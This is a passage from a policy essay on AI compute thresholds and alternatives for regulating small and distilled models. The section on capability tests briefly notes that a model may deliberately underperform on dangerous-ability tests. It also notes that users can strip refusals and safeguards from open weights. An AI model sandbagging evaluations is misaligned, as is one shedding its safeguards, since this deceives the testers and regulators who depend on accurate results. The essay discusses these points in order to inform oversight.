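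The threshold does not itself slow progress in small models. It gains time only if a government acts on the test results, or if developers keep stronger models and their outputs away from people who would distil them. If a dangerous ability first appeared in a small model, the threshold would give no warning. No example is known, but specialised models make this more plausible because they can be good at one task without being generally advanced.

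### Raising or lowering the threshold

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP so that regulators can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They suggest reviewing it twice a year. Another option is to set it automatically at a tenth of the largest known training run. Given the size of Grok-3's training run, that threshold would be at least 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It would probably cover around 15 new models a year, even if training compute kept growing.

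Pressure to change the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold has increased. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. The July amendments to the AI Act left the threshold unchanged.

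Raising the threshold would save regulators time, but it would remove the presumption of systemic risk from some large open-weight models, such as Llama 3.1 405B, and would not address small ones.

A compute threshold low enough to cover small models would also cover much else. The table applies Heim and Koessler's 2024 rental prices and the 6ND formula to a series of possible thresholds.

| Threshold, FLOP | Chip rental for one run | Examples of models it would add |
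|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ (current) | $7 million | None |
| 10²⁴ | $700,000 | Qwen3-8B, Kimi K2 |
| 5 × 10²³ | $350,000 | Llama 3 8B, LFM2.5-2.6B |
| 10²³ | $70,000 | SmolLM3 3B, OLMo-7B |
| 5 × 10²² | $35,000 | Llama 2 7B, LFM2.5-350M |
| 2 × 10²² | $14,000 | MobileLLM-R1, the *Deep Ignorance* models |

Prices have probably fallen since 2024. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. If the threshold were 10²³ FLOP, a university department could afford a training run that triggered the full systemic-risk duties, including testing for dangerous abilities and protecting the weights from theft. That protection would make little sense for a model whose developers intend to publish the weights.

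A compute threshold low enough to cover the small reasoning model MobileLLM-R1 would also cover safety research. Researchers used about as much compute to train each of the *Deep Ignorance* models, which they built to study how to remove dangerous knowledge. A very low threshold might work if it required only a short registration form, but regulators would have to deal with hundreds of models and would learn little about most of them.

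Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that thresholds give developers another reason to use less compute, which speeds up the progress that makes the thresholds obsolete. This incentive could matter for models just below the threshold, but it doesn't explain overtraining. Developers of 8B models spend extra training compute to save money on inference, and they are so far below 10²⁵ FLOP that the threshold gives them no reason to use less.

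### Counting the teacher's compute

Pistillo and Villalobos propose two ways to deal with distillation. The first would apply the extra duties to any student model whose teacher was above the threshold. The second would lower the threshold for distilled models tenfold, to 10²⁴ FLOP in the EU.

The first rule could cover models of any size, but it would not cover the many small models whose teachers are also below the threshold. These include the students of the two large Qwen3 models that Alibaba used as teachers. One teacher has 32 billion parameters, and training it on 36 trillion tokens took about 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The other has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion for each token, so training it on the same number of tokens took about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

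The lower threshold would cover a distilled 8B model trained on 36 trillion tokens, which takes 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but not a 0.6B model trained on the same text. The tenfold reduction is also based on the high end of the estimated savings.

Erben and colleagues would count the compute a teacher model uses while helping to train a particular student, but not the compute used to train the teacher originally, because nobody has a reliable way to work out how much of that benefits the student. In one common method, the teacher gives a probability for each possible next token, and the student learns to match these probabilities. If a 405B teacher did this for all 15 trillion tokens of an 8B student's training, it would use 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 17 times as much as the student's own training and enough to cross the EU threshold.

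The result depends heavily on the counting rules. A developer could get a lower total by using the teacher for only a tenth of the text. The teacher's probabilities could also help train other students. Erben's team would exclude most data that developers can reuse in this way, so it is unclear whether the probabilities should count.

Enforcement would be even harder when a company distils a competitor's closed model. The company may not know how much compute the competitor used, and it has good reason not to admit the distillation. Shared wrong answers, as in Li's study, can raise suspicion but can't prove that distillation took place. Teacher rules would therefore work best for companies that openly distil their own large models, such as Meta with Muse Glimmer.

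### Capability tests, company size and designation

Tests of dangerous abilities come closer to measuring risk than compute does. Heim and Koessler recommend using them after the compute filter, but they list several weaknesses. Small changes in a question can alter the result, and failing a test doesn't prove a model lacks the ability. Developers can choose favourable tests, and a model may deliberately underperform. For open weights, testers also have to remove the model's refusals and add suitable tools, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

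*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* argues that compute and cost may be the only practical measures until governments can run good tests themselves. Governments have begun to do this, and AISI and CAISI have now tested several leading open models. Neither could examine all of the millions of models on Hugging Face, so they still need a way to choose which ones to test.

Performance relative to size might be a better filter for small models. Regulators could test a release only if it clearly beat earlier open models that run on the same kind of hardware. Nobody seems to have tried this. The filter would cover the models that give ordinary users the most new ability and ignore most altered copies and research models. Developers could avoid testing by not publishing scores, so regulators would have to run some benchmarks themselves.

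A rule based on the developer's size is easier to apply. California and New York already use a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, but only for developers whose models also pass 10²⁶ FLOP. Without the compute condition, such a rule would cover every small model from companies like Google and Meta, which can afford the tests and whose models reach many users. It would probably miss start-ups such as Liquid AI and Arcee AI, and a foreign developer's revenue may be hard to verify. A model's danger also doesn't depend on how much its developer earns, so revenue is better for identifying which developers can meet regulatory duties than which models are risky.

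Designating individual models avoids the need for a general rule. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out that a developer who distils a model to get below 10²⁵ FLOP may not escape designation, because the EU can use other evidence of the model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues also treat designation as a backstop that allows the compute threshold to be imperfect.

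Designation could impose duties on one unusual model without affecting hundreds of harmless ones. But someone has to notice the model first, and the EU's standard, which requires a model to match the most advanced ones, would exclude most small models. Designation also works badly once the weights are public. The Commission could order the developer to assess the risks or stop distributing the model, but people who had already downloaded it could keep using it.

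### Duties at the point of use

Rules could instead apply when someone uses a model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways to do this, grouped into monitoring, verification and enforcement. Major companies already use the technology behind 15 of them in commercial products. Such rules could address long reasoning and repeated attempts, which training thresholds do not cover.

Identity checks, limits on customers' compute use and blocks on harmful requests all depend on a company hosting the model and controlling access to it. A government can inspect or fine that company if it doesn't apply these controls.

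These mechanisms work well only if the company running the model cooperates and the user has limited skill. When the model runs on a laptop, no such company is involved, and the user can remove any safeguards from the software or the weights. Ansari therefore treats local use as a gap in their coverage.

Building controls into hardware would be slow and intrusive. Existing laptops and gaming cards would still work without them, and Puri's comparison suggests that a limit strict enough to stop a harmful campaign would also interfere with ordinary office work.

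Pistillo and Villalobos suggest another way to account for use, which is to convert unusually high inference compute into an equivalent amount of training compute and add it to the model's total. This could work for a hosted service with a fixed reasoning budget. But the developer of an open-weight model can't know how many answers a user will ask for, so there is no single number to add.

Some controls outside the model can still work when people run it on their own computers. A fraudster needs to send emails, open accounts and receive money, and the companies that provide these services can look for suspicious behaviour. Sites that share models can also remove altered copies with dangerous abilities, which would make those copies harder to find.

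### Preparing for wide access

If small models will eventually gain an ability regardless of the threshold, governments can use the time before then to reduce the harm it could do. They might help organisations patch software faster, improve fraud detection or require banks to confirm unusual payments by a second method. These measures also protect against attackers who use closed models or no AI, so much of the spending would be worthwhile even if the forecast was wrong.

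The costs fall on many organisations instead of a few developers, and those with little money or technical skill may adapt slowly. Some harms are also much harder to defend against than others. Nobody can reverse the release of a dangerous pathogen the way a bank can reverse a suspicious payment. Heim and Koessler accept that a threshold might have to stay below the level of the leading models if society fails to keep up.

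Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks governments should keep the option of a much stronger response. The proposed system would ban training above a set amount of compute, require large groups of AI chips to be in monitored data centres, and restrict research that makes training more efficient. Without the research restrictions, the compute limit would have to keep falling. Barnett argues that such control would probably become infeasible if one consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

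The proposal would use compute thresholds to prevent dangerous models from existing, which is much harder than choosing which models to test. It would need international inspections and limits on research with many peaceful uses. Barnett argues for acting before training because governments could not verify afterwards that every copy of a dangerous model had been deleted. That argument is particularly strong for small open-weight models, which people can copy in minutes and run at home. But the small models released so far don't appear to have abilities that would justify such measures, and societies can partly adapt to the fraud and disinformation these models make easier.
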